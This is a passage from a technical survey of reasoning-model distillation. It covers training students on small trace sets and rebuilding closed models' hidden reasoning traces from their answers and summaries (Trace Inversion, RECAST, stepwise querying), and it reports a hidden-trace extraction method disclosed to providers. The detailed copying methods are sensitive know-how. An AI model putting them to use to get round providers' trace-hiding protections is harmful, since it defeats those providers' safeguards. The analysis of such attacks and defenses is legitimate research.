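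They then filtered for quality, difficulty and diversity. Removing failed requests and badly formatted text left 51,581 questions. To exclude easy ones, they tried the questions on two ordinary Qwen models and dropped any that either model could solve, which left 24,496. They sorted these by subject, then repeatedly picked a subject at random and drew a question from it, favoring questions with long traces. They also took 384 questions directly from sources they considered especially good.

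The final 1,000 examples contain 4.7 million tokens, about 1/900 of DeepSeek's collection. Muennighoff and colleagues kept wrong answers because they wanted to capture the reasoning process. Their grader, Claude 3.7, judged only 53.6% of the answers correct.

The student model was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model that Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, or about seven processor-hours. At the $2 per processor-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own training, this would cost about $14, not counting the cost of collecting the traces.

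### Training and forced thinking

Some of s1's published scores also depend on a technique called budget forcing. When the model tries to end its trace, the researchers block the token that would end it and add the word "Wait", so the model has to continue. In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry", then rereads the question after the "Wait" and counts three.

The table separates the two effects. All figures are percentages of problems solved.

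| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| After training on 1,000 traces | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| With forced extra thinking as well | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Gemini teacher | 60.0 | not tested | not tested |
| o1-preview | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |

Most of the gain came from training, after which the model solved seven more of the 30 AIME problems. Budget forcing added another two, but it stopped helping after about six uses, and too much of it sent the model into repetitive loops. The model beat o1-preview in mathematics but was still far behind in graduate-level science, where it probably lacked some of the necessary knowledge.

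The size of the training gain depends on the starting score, which is uncertain. Li and colleagues measured 16.7% on AIME for the same untrained model, ten points below the score Muennighoff and colleagues measured. AIME has so few problems that small differences in how researchers run the test can change the result a good deal.

The choice of questions mattered. A student trained on 1,000 random examples from the pool scored 36.7% on AIME. One trained on examples spread evenly across subjects, regardless of difficulty, scored 26.7%, the same as before training. Training on the 1,000 longest traces helped with science but gave worse results overall than training on the chosen 1,000. Training on all of the roughly 59,000 examples took 394 processor-hours, and the resulting model solved one more AIME problem than the model trained on the chosen 1,000. The margin of error for the gain from the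 full pool runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so the result doesn't show that the other 58,000 examples were useless.

The end of a trace mattered too. When the researchers cut training examples off at 4,096 tokens, 74% of them lost their endings, so the student saw few examples of how to finish. Its traces on AIME were three times as long, and it scored 30% instead of 50%.

### Replacing Gemini's traces with R1's

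A week after releasing s1, Muennighoff and colleagues released s1.1. They kept the 1,000 questions and the training procedure but used DeepSeek-R1 to generate new traces. Without budget forcing, the score rose from 50.0% to 56.7% on AIME 2024 and from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2025. Using budget forcing to make s1.1 think longer did not raise its score on either exam.

R1 was better at math than the Gemini model, and the grader judged 63.0% of R1's answers correct, so better traces may account for the improvement. Traces from Claude 3.7 also worked less well than R1's, but the researchers did not publish those scores. An open model's traces were thus better training data for this purpose than those of two closed models whose thinking was visible.

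Muennighoff and colleagues list DeepSeek's own 32-billion-parameter student at 49.6% on AIME 2025, a score s1.1 matched with about one eight-hundredth as many training examples. On AIME 2024 they give the student two scores, 72.6% from DeepSeek's report and 58.3% in a later table, so s1.1 was either well behind it or nearly level.

### Do the traces activate what is already there?

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that so few traces were enough because the student model had already seen a great deal of reasoning during pretraining, and fine-tuning "just activates" it. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) turn this into a general hypothesis in *LIMO*, arguing that a few good demonstrations can bring out reasoning of any complexity if a model has the relevant knowledge and enough room to write out its thinking.

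They trained their own model on 817 examples selected from tens of millions of problems. It started from the same Qwen model as s1 and scored 57.1% on AIME 2024. The Qwen model scored 50.2% when trained instead on 114,000 examples written by R1. When trained on 100,000 short worked solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection, it scored 6.5%, ten points lower than its score before training.

Ye and colleagues tested the role of prior knowledge by training an older Qwen model of the same size and design on the same 817 examples. The older model, which had been pretrained on less and lower-quality mathematical text, reached only 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH-500. However, the newer model had scored 79.4% on MATH-500 before training on these examples, so its better starting point, rather than a greater benefit from the traces, explains much of the difference.

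Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. They trained each of two Qwen models on many traces for several hundred problems that the model already solved in at least seven of eight attempts. Its scores on other tests rose about as much as after training on 3,000 random problems. The models cannot have gained much from answers they already knew. The teacher was also smaller than the students, so it probably didn't teach them much new mathematics.

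Li and colleagues found two further signs of activation. Their student learned as well when they trained only a small set of added weights, less than 5% of the model's size. Earlier researchers had found this method poor at teaching new knowledge. Li and colleagues also let models that had not been trained on traces make many attempts at olympiad problems, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. With training on traces, a model did about as well in one attempt as it did in 2 to 16 attempts without it. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved fewer than 10% of the problems even with eight attempts, gained little from training.

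Activation cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Javaheri and colleagues' pass@k results suggest that distillation also adds some new ability. Having all the component skills is not always enough, either. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tried to teach models to solve cryptarithms, puzzles in which symbols stand for digits. The base model did the column arithmetic correctly at least 97% of the time and recognized a correct assignment of digits 71% of the time. But no model in the study learned from traces to search for the assignment. The student models wrote sentences that looked like checks, but their verdicts did not depend on the evidence.

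The paper's explanation is that this kind of search cannot be written out as a faithful forward argument, so there was no good trace to imitate. A defender of the LIMO hypothesis could therefore reply that its second condition, a good demonstration, was not met. That is fair, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since any failure could be blamed on poor demonstrations.

### What in a trace does the teaching

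As the opening section described, Li and colleagues' student coped with wrong answers and random digits but not with shuffled steps. Yu and colleagues have since tested wrong answers on a larger scale. They sorted 48,000 traces by whether the final answer was right and trained separate students on each group. Across several models, the wrong traces gave 94.7% of the improvement in mathematics that the right ones gave. One student's score on the same problems whose wrong solutions it had studied rose from 13.1% to 34.6%. Someone copying a model can therefore benefit from its traces without knowing the right answers.

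Li and colleagues also removed every sentence with a word such as "wait" or "but" that signals a change of mind, and the average score fell by only 3.3 points. Scores fell more when they disrupted the order and connection of the steps. The table gives average scores on four mathematics tests after Li and colleagues altered a share of the steps in each trace. The untrained student averaged 56.7%.

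| Share of steps altered | Shuffled | Deleted | Replaced by steps from other traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 62.3 | 62.3 | 63.7 |
| Two thirds | 57.2 | 53.5 | 52.0 |
| All | 56.1 | 49.5 | 44.5 |

The student models trained on damaged traces learned the style of reasoning without its function. The student trained on shuffled steps opened more than 92% of its responses with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. The student trained on replaced steps referred to earlier cases that it had never written.

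A second set of experiments seems to contradict this. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes. The traces recorded the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, so a program could check every line. With 500,000 examples, a model trained only on the correct paths solved 10.0% of new mazes, and one trained on full traces solved 79.9%. A model trained on the correct path for each maze but the trace from a different maze solved 83.3%. On another type of maze, the model trained on swapped traces solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for the one trained on correct traces.

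In Li and colleagues' experiment, steps from other problems left the student worse than before, while in the maze experiment, entire traces from other problems helped enormously. This is partly because a swapped maze trace is still a coherent run of one algorithm, whereas replacing individual steps makes the trace contradictory. Valmeekam and colleagues also found that swapping only some of the traces lowered accuracy, but that it recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. They concluded that consistency matters more than meaning.

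The student models also had different training histories. Li and colleagues started with a model that already used its own text to work on a problem, and incoherent examples could disrupt that habit. A model trained from scratch had no such habit and may have learned to use the extra tokens for computation that the words do not describe, although the experiment did not test this. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results with a pretrained 8-billion-parameter model, so the difference in training history is probably not the full explanation.

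The maze result also fits poorly with Altabaa and colleagues' measure, which gives no value to steps unrelated to the answer. The swapped traces helped the maze models in some way other than supplying information about the problem. For language models, the safest reading is that a useful trace has to be logically coherent, even if its facts are wrong.

### Students that cannot use long traces

Long traces can be worse than short ones for a small student. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten students on 7,500 mathematics problems, with either the long traces of a reasoning model or the short solutions of an ordinary one. These are the average scores of the Qwen students on five tests.

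| Student size (billions of parameters) | Long traces | Short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5 | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3 | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7 | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14 | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32 | 73.0 | 59.3 |

The Llama students followed the same pattern, with long traces starting to work better than short ones somewhere between 3 and 8 billion parameters. A small model specialized in mathematics had less trouble with long traces than a general one of the same size, so small models probably struggle partly because they lack background knowledge. Mixing one long trace with every four short solutions raised the 3-billion-parameter student's score to 45.9%, higher than either kind alone.

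More data may also overcome the difficulty. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student learned mathematics well from about 80 times as many long traces. For someone with a small student and little data, the worked solution that a provider shows may be more useful than the trace it hides.

### Matching the trace to the student

Research from 2026 has looked at which traces work best for a particular student model, rather than which traces are good in general. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, paired 11 teachers with five students. The strongest teachers often did not produce the best students. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, averaged 88.3% on four mathematics tests, but a Llama student trained on its traces reached only 15.2%. The same student reached 28.2% with traces from a Qwen model one thirtieth the size.

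Yang and colleagues can predict much of this before training. For each token in a trace, they compute its surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability the student gave it, and its rank, which is 1 for the student's most probable token, 2 for the next, and so on. The rank-surprisal ratio of a trace is

(sum of the ranks) / (sum of the surprisals),

and a low value is good. Suppose a token has a probability of 10% and is the student's second choice. Its ratio is 2/2.3, or about 0.9. A token the student was already 90% sure of has a ratio of about 9.5, because there is almost nothing to learn from it. One with a probability of 0.1% that ranks fortieth has a ratio of about 5.8, because it is too foreign. The best traces contain many tokens that the student would not have chosen but had considered.

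Across the five students, this ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with performance after training (1 would mean a perfect ordering). Computing it takes only a small sample of traces, so a copier could use it to decide which model to copy.

Rewriting a trace can also make it better training text than the teacher's original. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) notes that a correct trace can teach badly if it skips steps, elaborates needlessly or uses unfamiliar wording. Its method adapts traces to the student model. On questions that require combining several facts, four student models learned more from the adapted traces than from the originals or from answers alone. *TraceForge* reports that, with the same questions and answers, traces in the style of the student's own model family beat the teacher's traces by 3.7 and 7.1 points.

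### How tight a limit on volume would have to be

A provider could show its traces but limit how many each customer sees. At 100 a day, one account would take ten days to collect 1,000 traces, the number s1 used, and several accounts would be faster. Many honest developers would reach that limit on their first morning of testing.

The figure of 1,000 somewhat understates the effort of copying. Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 traces and used their lengths to choose the best 1,000, and a random 1,000 worked much less well. But a copier can do most of the selection in advance. Ye and colleagues used open models to find hard problems, and a provider that bills for hidden reasoning reveals the length of each trace anyway.

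A small collection of traces is also more useful when a model trains on it repeatedly. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model 128 times on the same 400 traces. It scored 12 to 26 points higher than the same model trained once on 51,200 traces, with the same number of training updates. One reason is that models trained for a single pass often didn't stop writing. They finished only 24% of their responses, compared with 89% after 32 passes over a smaller set.

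Additional traces can still help, especially from a good teacher. With 16 passes over traces from an 8-billion-parameter teacher, going from 400 to 1,600 traces raised the student's average score from 26.1% to 35.5%. With a much weaker teacher, the same increase made almost no difference. Li and colleagues' student gained 15 points on average from 16,000 R1 traces and was still improving at 64,000.

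A limit in the thousands would therefore keep a copier from getting some of the later gains, which matter most when the teacher is strong, but it would do little to prevent the first large improvement.

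## Rebuilding reasoning traces from answers and summaries

If a provider shows no traces, a copier still has the model's answers, and perhaps its summaries, and can try to reconstruct the missing traces from them. Zhang and colleagues' method for this, Trace Inversion, produced the trace for GPT-5.4 mini's vector problem in the opening section.

### How Trace Inversion works

The copier starts with an open reasoning model, the surrogate, whose traces anyone can record. Zhang and colleagues collected the surrogate's traces and answers for 10,000 questions and had a language model condense each trace into a summary that resembled GPT-5.4 mini's summaries in length and style. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, called the inversion model, to write the trace from the question, summary and answer.

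Next they spent $173 asking GPT-5.4 mini 10,000 new questions, and the inversion model rebuilt reasoning traces from its answers and summaries. They trained the student on each question, followed by the rebuilt trace and GPT-5.4 mini's answer. For providers that return only answers, they used a separate inversion model trained without summaries.

They tried two surrogates. DeepSeek-R1 is about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini. The other, the smallest of DeepSeek's R1 students, is far weaker, scoring 32.6% on JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, where GPT-5.4 mini scores 85.1%. (Figures for an older target, GPT-5 mini, still circulate from the paper's first version.)

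Zhang and colleagues also ran the method on R1 as if its traces were hidden, to see how close the rebuilt traces came to the real ones. R1's traces averaged about 6,130 tokens, and those rebuilt with the weak surrogate averaged about 4,970. The rebuilt traces scored 52.8 out of 100 for token overlap with the originals, or 49.0 without summaries. The same Qwen model, prompted but not trained for the task, wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens and scored 35.4.

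The overlap score is weak evidence that the reasoning matches, because any two solutions to the same problem share many words and numbers. The comparison also lacks an independent trace from another model for the same question, which would show how much overlap to expect by default.

### Why knowing the answer helps

It is often easier to explain why an answer is right than to find it. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RAVR*, give this a precise form. Suppose a model writes the trace z for a question x with probability P(z | x), the trace leads to the right answer with probability s(z), and the model's overall chance of answering correctly is μ. By Bayes' rule,

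P(z | x, right answer) = P(z | x) × s(z) / μ.

If a model answers a question correctly in 1% of its attempts, giving it the right answer makes a trace that always leads to that answer 100 times as likely. Lin and colleagues tested this idea on 50 questions that a small Qwen model had failed in all eight attempts. When they supplied the answers, the model wrote derivations that GPT-5 judged coherent for more than half of the questions.

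The formula also favors every trace that reaches the correct answer, even if its steps are unsound. If half of a model's correct answers come from mistakes that happen to cancel out, half of the traces it produces after seeing the answer will still contain such mistakes.

One of the rebuilt traces that Zhang and colleagues published has an error of this kind. In the problem, dividing a platoon into groups of 7 or groups of 12 leaves two soldiers over, and the task is to find how many soldiers must join for both divisions to leave no one over. Most of the trace correctly derives the answer, 82, but one passage contains the equation 84 + (84 − 2) = 82, whose left side is actually 166.

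The task is also easier when GPT-5.4 mini's answer includes a short derivation, as in the vector problem, because the inversion model then only has to fill the gaps between the steps in the answer.

### What the students gained

The test on R1 is the most informative because the true traces are available for comparison and the surrogate is much weaker than the target. The students were a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the percentage of problems each student solved. All rebuilt traces came from the weak surrogate's inversion model.

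| Training text | MATH-500, Qwen | MATH-500, Llama | JEEBench, Qwen | JEEBench, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 42.1 | 28.3 | 16.6 |
| R1's answers | 61.0 | 44.0 | 21.6 | 17.2 |
| R1's summaries and answers | 63.0 | 45.8 | 24.0 | 18.2 |
| Weak surrogate's own traces | 63.2 | 48.8 | 19.7 | 11.3 |
| Traces rebuilt from answers | 66.4 | 44.8 | 29.7 | 16.3 |
| Traces rebuilt from summaries and answers | 71.8 | 50.2 | 36.3 | 24.2 |
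| R1's true traces | 72.2 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 23.8 |

For a copier with a weak surrogate, most of the value came from the summaries. With summaries, the rebuilt traces gave Qwen about half the benefit of the true ones on JEEBench, and Llama about half on MATH-500. On JEEBench, Llama did as well with rebuilt traces as with true ones. Without summaries, the students ended up close to where they had started, and Qwen lost almost five points on MATH-500.

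Training on R1's answers lowered Qwen's MATH-500 score from 71.2% to 61.0%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Alibaba had already optimized this model for the test, so that almost any further training would hurt it. The original model is a better baseline than the answer-trained student, because a method can beat that student by ten points without improving on the original.

This matters even more for the results on GPT-5.4 mini.

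| Training text | MATH-500, Qwen | MATH-500, Llama | JEEBench, Qwen | JEEBench, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 42.1 | 28.3 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 13.0 | 27.6 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers | 19.8 | 16.4 | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| Weak surrogate's own traces | 63.2 | 48.8 | 19.7 | 11.3 |
| Rebuilt traces, weak surrogate | 73.2 | 48.3 | 31.6 | 16.8 |
| R1's own traces | 72.2 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 23.8 |
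| Rebuilt traces, R1 as surrogate | 76.0 | 52.4 | 43.7 | 19.9 |
| The same, without summaries | 71.8 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 16.6 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasize comparisons between students trained on rebuilt traces and students trained on other data. Qwen scored 31.6% on JEEBench after training on rebuilt traces and 19.7% after training on the weak surrogate's own traces, a difference of 11.9 points. Llama scored 52.4% on MATH-500 after training on rebuilt traces and 16.4% after training on GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers, a difference of 36 points. The gains over the untrained students are smaller, at 3.3 points for Qwen and 10.3 points for Llama.

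The score of 16.4% mostly reflects damage from training. The same student scored 45.8% when it trained on R1's answers, with summaries in nearly the same style. On LiveCodeBench, the programming test, Qwen's score fell from 28.9% to zero after training on GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the drop, but it seems more likely that something in the form of GPT-5.4 mini's output stopped the students from answering in the format the tests expect than that Qwen forgot how to program.

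Rebuilt traces from GPT-5.4 mini did not help with programming. Qwen's LiveCodeBench score at best stayed the same, and Llama's fell from 13.1% to about 10%. R1's true traces lowered Llama's score just as much.

All these scores were measured right after fine-tuning. Javaheri and colleagues found that, after subsequent reinforcement learning, a student trained on traces expanded from summaries performed about as well as one trained on full traces.

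### How much the closed model contributed

A copier who uses R1 as the surrogate already has R1's traces and could train the student on them. Across six comparisons, including LiveCodeBench, training on traces rebuilt from GPT-5.4 mini gave better results than training on R1's own traces in two, the same in one and worse in three. Scores were about two points lower on average, so the copier would have paid for 10,000 queries without any overall gain. Llama scored at most 57.6% on MATH-500 when trained on a mixture of rebuilt traces and R1's own, compared with 59.6% when trained on R1's traces alone.

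This is not very surprising when R1 is as strong as the target. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect their method to help most when the target is much better than any surrogate the copier has.

The results with the weak surrogate give some support to that. The rebuilt traces beat the surrogate's own in five of six comparisons, so the students learned something that the surrogate could not have taught them directly. But it did not have to come from a closed model. The students did better in three of the four comparisons in the tables when the same inversion model worked from R1's answers and summaries than when it worked from GPT-5.4 mini's.

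Zhang and colleagues did not run a control in which the inversion model received the weak surrogate's own answers to the same questions. If the students had done equally well in that control, the improvement would have come from the inversion model, which is larger than the surrogate, rather than from the stronger model's answers.

The gains may also grow with the number of questions. With R1 as the surrogate, Qwen's MATH-500 score rose from 67.0% with 5,000 questions to 80.8% with 15,000, which is almost ten points above the untrained model's score. It is unknown whether R1's own traces would have done as well at that scale.

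### Three replications with different results

Three papers from October and November 2026 reran Trace Inversion and reported widely different results. Each paper promotes a rival method, so there was little incentive to get the best results from Trace Inversion.

*Stepwise-Querying* (Yu, Wang and Wang, 2026) used the same two students, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 as teachers. Trace Inversion raised scores over the untrained students by 4.5 to 11.3 points on MATH-500 and by 5 to 11 points on LiveCodeBench. The original experiment had found almost no benefit on LiveCodeBench. In all 16 comparisons, Trace Inversion worked better than training on a full explanation that the teacher wrote on request.

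In their own method, they ask the teacher for a brief solution, then ask it in separate queries to derive, check and, if necessary, correct each step. This requires no inversion model. The assembled explanations beat Trace Inversion in 15 of 16 comparisons, by up to 3.9 points. Hiding the traces doesn't prevent this method if the model still answers follow-up questions.

Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, found that training on inverted traces had almost no effect on performance in competition mathematics. They used a smaller inversion model, no summaries, and a 1.5-billion-parameter student. The student scored 15.0% on MATH-500 before training and between 13.4% and 17.0% after training on inverted traces from three different teachers.

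The third result, in *TraceForge*, is much worse. A student trained on inverted traces for GPT-6.1's answers scored 3.7% and 6.6% on two programming tests at the end of training, after reaching 22% and 43% earlier. When trained on the same answers with traces written in the style of its own model family, the student ended near 60% on both. The paper promotes a commercial service that sells such traces, and it reports only one training run for each method. Still, it gives a plausible reason for the poor scores, which is that the inverted traces had a generic voice and often restated the answer instead of deriving it.

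Shen and colleagues trained their own reconstruction model to prefer real reasoning traces over made-up ones. For each question and answer, they paired the trace the answering model had written with one that a model had made up after being shown the answer. The training data came from four open models and only 433 programming problems.

They then applied it to GPT-5.6-Luna, a closed OpenAI model. The student's score on GSM8K, a grade-school math test, rose from 27.2% to 42.8% with Luna's answers alone and to 51.8% when rebuilt traces were added. On MATH-500, it rose from 15.0% to 23.4% with answers alone and to 29.8% with both. The answers accounted for more than half of the improvement on both tests.

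Training the same student on the real traces and answers of four open models gave 48% to 57% on GSM8K and 19% to 27% on MATH-500. Luna therefore offered at most a small advantage, and only on the harder test, MATH-500. Some of the improvement probably came from learning to answer in the expected format, because the untrained student scored 0.2% on a multiple-choice science test where guessing would give about 25%.

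### Traces that argue backward from the answer

A trace written toward a known answer can be poor training data even when it is correct. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model write traces for 935 mathematics problems, once without the answers and once with each answer in the prompt and a request for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only traces with correct answers and trained a copy of the model on each set.

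On MATH-500, the copy trained on the first set scored 95.1%, which is within noise of its score before training, while the other copy scored 78.9%. On AIME problems, the gap between the two copies was 27 points.

Traces written with the answer in view often state it near the beginning and then argue for it. A student model that learns this habit loses accuracy on new problems, where it has no answer to argue for. Lee and colleagues restored most of the lost accuracy by taking the traces that gave the answer early and deleting only the line where it first appeared.

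The prompt's instructions did more harm than the answer itself. When the prompt still contained the answer but told the model to derive the solution first, the student scored 90.7%. With more neutral instructions, it scored about 94%. A weaker student can also gain from flawed traces. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter R1 student rose from 79.6% to 82.4% after training on them, though it reached 89.7% with traces written without the answers.

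Other papers support the same conclusion. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) found that giving models the correct answer did not consistently improve the quality of their steps. In *Learning from Repaired Reasoning* (2026), a model with a reference solution skipped part of the derivation, writing that it could accept a claim because it was in the solution.

Trace Inversion may avoid some of this damage because its inversion model learns from traces that the surrogate wrote before it had an answer, and these usually work toward the result. A copier who only prompts a model to fill in the reasoning doesn't get this benefit.

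*RECAST* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) relies on prompting and uses only the question and the closed model's final answer. A second model writes a first-person account of how the answer might have been reached, and a third removes stray remarks and early mentions of the result. The third model is not allowed to add any mathematics, so it cannot repair a missing step.

The instructions forbid the writing model to reveal the answer before the end, and the results from Lee and colleagues suggest that this should help. But *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that suppressing the answer's content tied the reasoning more closely to the answer.

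There is no evidence yet on whether student models can learn from RECAST's traces. Wang and colleagues ran the full system on a single MATH-500 problem with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and got a trace of 1,297 tokens in about half a minute. They report similar successes with GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3, but they did not train any student models and explicitly make no claim about accuracy. Trying to rebuild a trace now takes little effort, though, since one prompt to a coding agent installs and runs the system.

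### A useful trace need not be a faithful one

A reconstruction is faithful if it matches what the teacher wrote, and useful if a student learns from it. Shen and colleagues measured faithfulness and usefulness separately. For each MATH-500 problem, they rebuilt one trace from a model's answer and another from a different model's answer with the same final result. A judge then chose which reconstruction was closer to the first model's actual trace.

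The trace rebuilt from the model's own answer won 57% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It won about 61% of the time even for a model family not in the training data. An answer therefore carries some information about how the model reasoned, but not much. Yet the student learned better from traces rebuilt by the same method than from the true ones in 10 of 12 comparisons on mathematics and science.

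Asking whether a trace looks genuine does not help either. In TraceForge, a judge gave real traces an average 66% probability of being real and rebuilt traces 68%. When a second model picked the most convincing of four rebuilt traces, the average for rebuilt traces rose to 82%.

Reconstruction threatens the provider's commercial advantage but not the confidentiality of the original trace, which matters for the other reasons to hide traces. A customer can't reliably learn from a rebuilt trace why an agent deleted a file, because another model made the trace up from the outcome. A rebuilt trace also doesn't help someone find private information that is in the real trace but not in the answer.

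### Where reconstruction should fail

The hardness results for answer-only learning also imply that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast method can rebuild good traces from answers alone for every function. With such a method, a copier could train a step-supervised learner on the rebuilt traces and so learn any of these functions quickly from answers, which the hardness results rule out.

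The parity task is an example of what would go wrong. For the eight-bit string used earlier, the answer is 0, and 38 of the 70 possible sets of four positions give that answer. Each of the 38 has its own list of running parities ending in 0. An inversion model that does not know the secret set could write any of these lists, and the trace would look perfect. But 37 of them teach the wrong positions, and the model's choice would vary from one example to the next.

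An inversion model avoids this problem if it has already learned the method elsewhere. That was largely true in the GPT-5.4 mini experiments, which used public questions that R1 could also solve. Reconstruction should be hardest when a closed model uses a method that the copier's models cannot carry out and returns only the result. The final number from a long calculation contains little information about the steps, whereas a written proof includes much of the derivation.

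The same conclusion follows from Bayes' rule. The student described earlier writes a sound 1,000-step trace only about once in 10⁴⁶ attempts. If it also reaches the right answer by luck once in a thousand attempts, then knowing the answer makes a sound trace a thousand times as likely. That is still only about one in 10⁴³, so practically every trace it writes that ends in the right answer will get there by luck.

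Rebuilt traces are also weak at showing search, because an answer does not record which wrong branches the teacher tried. Zhang and colleagues describe their rebuilt traces as typically cleaner than R1's, with fewer dead ends, and think this may be why students sometimes learned better from them. Cleaner traces help when the student mainly needs to learn the steps of a derivation, but are a drawback when it has to learn to backtrack, as in Wei and Kim's maze.

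## Full traces against summaries once reinforcement learning follows

Most of the students in the previous section stopped training after imitating the rebuilt traces. A copier with enough computing power would go on to reinforcement learning, which might preserve the advantage of full traces or erase it. Two experiments from late 2026 tested this, with different results. Javaheri and colleagues found that a student trained on expanded summaries nearly caught up with one trained on full traces. OpenAI found that the student trained on full traces stayed well ahead.

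### Testing a defense on the copier's finished model

Javaheri and colleagues argue that research on distillation has used the wrong threat model, the set of assumptions about what an attacker wants and can do. Earlier studies trained a student model on a teacher's protected outputs, measured its score immediately, and counted a low score as a success for the defense. This test is fair only if the copier stops training at that point. A rival company would presumably use all the computing power it had, and DeepSeek alternated imitation and reinforcement learning when it built R1.

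The distillation experiment in Section 5.1.1 of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has the same limitation. Anthropic scored the student on cybersecurity tests without giving it reinforcement learning after the distillation. The experiment therefore measures what a copier gets from the first stage of training, which may not predict the finished model's performance well.

The argument matters only if copiers gain from combining the two methods. Combining them helped in every test, but by very different amounts. The table gives average scores on three mathematics tests: GSM8K, MATH-500 and Minerva Math, which is about as hard as MATH-500.

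| Student (billions of parameters) | Imitation alone | Reinforcement learning alone | Imitation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen, 1.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen, 3 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Llama, 3 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Gemma, 2 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |

Imitating a teacher before reinforcement learning added at most 1.3 points for the Qwen students over reinforcement learning alone, so a copier starting from one of these models would have lost very little without any access to the teacher. Llama and Gemma, which were much weaker at mathematics to begin with, gained six or seven points from imitating a teacher first.

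Javaheri and colleagues also compared two existing 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on the same tests. The one trained by reinforcement learning averaged 93.6%, while the one DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs averaged 91.4%. Copiers training large models therefore also have a reason to use reinforcement learning, although the two models had learned from different questions.

### Expanded summaries in the open-model test

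For the main test, Javaheri and colleagues used an open teacher, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained by reinforcement learning, so that they had its full traces. The student was Llama-3.2-3B, a base model from a different family. Another Qwen model condensed each trace into a list of steps with the key results but without the full derivations. A weak model, a 3-billion-parameter Llama about as small as the student, then expanded each summary into a complete solution. Unlike the inversion model in Trace Inversion, this expander needed no training.

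One student imitated the full traces and another the expanded summaries, on the same set of about 8,000 questions. Both then went through the same reinforcement learning on those questions. All figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Training | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Full traces | 33.4 | 13.7 | 12.4 |
| Expanded summaries | 24.0 | 10.3 | 10.4 |
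| Reinforcement learning alone | 40.7 | 17.3 | 14.8 |
| Full traces, then reinforcement learning | 48.7 | 23.6 | 19.4 |
| Expanded summaries, then reinforcement learning | 36.7 | 22.5 | 21.0 |

Before reinforcement learning, the student trained on expanded summaries scored lower on every test than the one trained on full traces. Afterwards, the two scored about the same on the harder tests, averaging 21.8% with expanded summaries and 21.5% with full traces, compared with 16.1% for reinforcement learning alone.

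On GSM8K, however, the student with expanded summaries finished 12 points behind the one with full traces and four points behind the one with no teacher. Javaheri and colleagues give more weight to the harder tests, because a copier is most likely to want help with problems it cannot already solve. They suspect that the training questions included too few easy problems. This is reasonable, but "the gap vanishes" describes only two of the three tests, and those two draw on the same collection of competition problems.

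Both students then went through a second round of imitation and reinforcement learning on harder questions. The student with expanded summaries recovered on GSM8K, scoring 49.0% against 48.4%. But the student with full traces moved ahead again on the harder tests, by 2.6 points on Minerva Math and 1.8 on MATH-500. The MATH-500 difference could easily be due to chance, since a score near 20% on 500 problems has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way.

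Two further comparisons show where the benefit came from. When the expander solved the questions without seeing the summaries, imitating its solutions added nothing to reinforcement learning, so the useful information must have come from the teacher. When the student imitated the unexpanded summaries, its score rose at first, but after reinforcement learning it was no better than a student that had skipped imitation.

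### The same test on three closed models

Javaheri and colleagues repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6 as teachers. They collected the summaries and answers that each provider returns, used the expander to put them in a common format and then lengthen them, and trained the same Llama student on the results. For Claude and GPT-5 mini, they also obtained the hidden traces with an extraction method that they had disclosed to the providers. Google had already blocked the method for Gemini, so they had no full-trace student to compare with the one trained on Gemini's expanded summaries.

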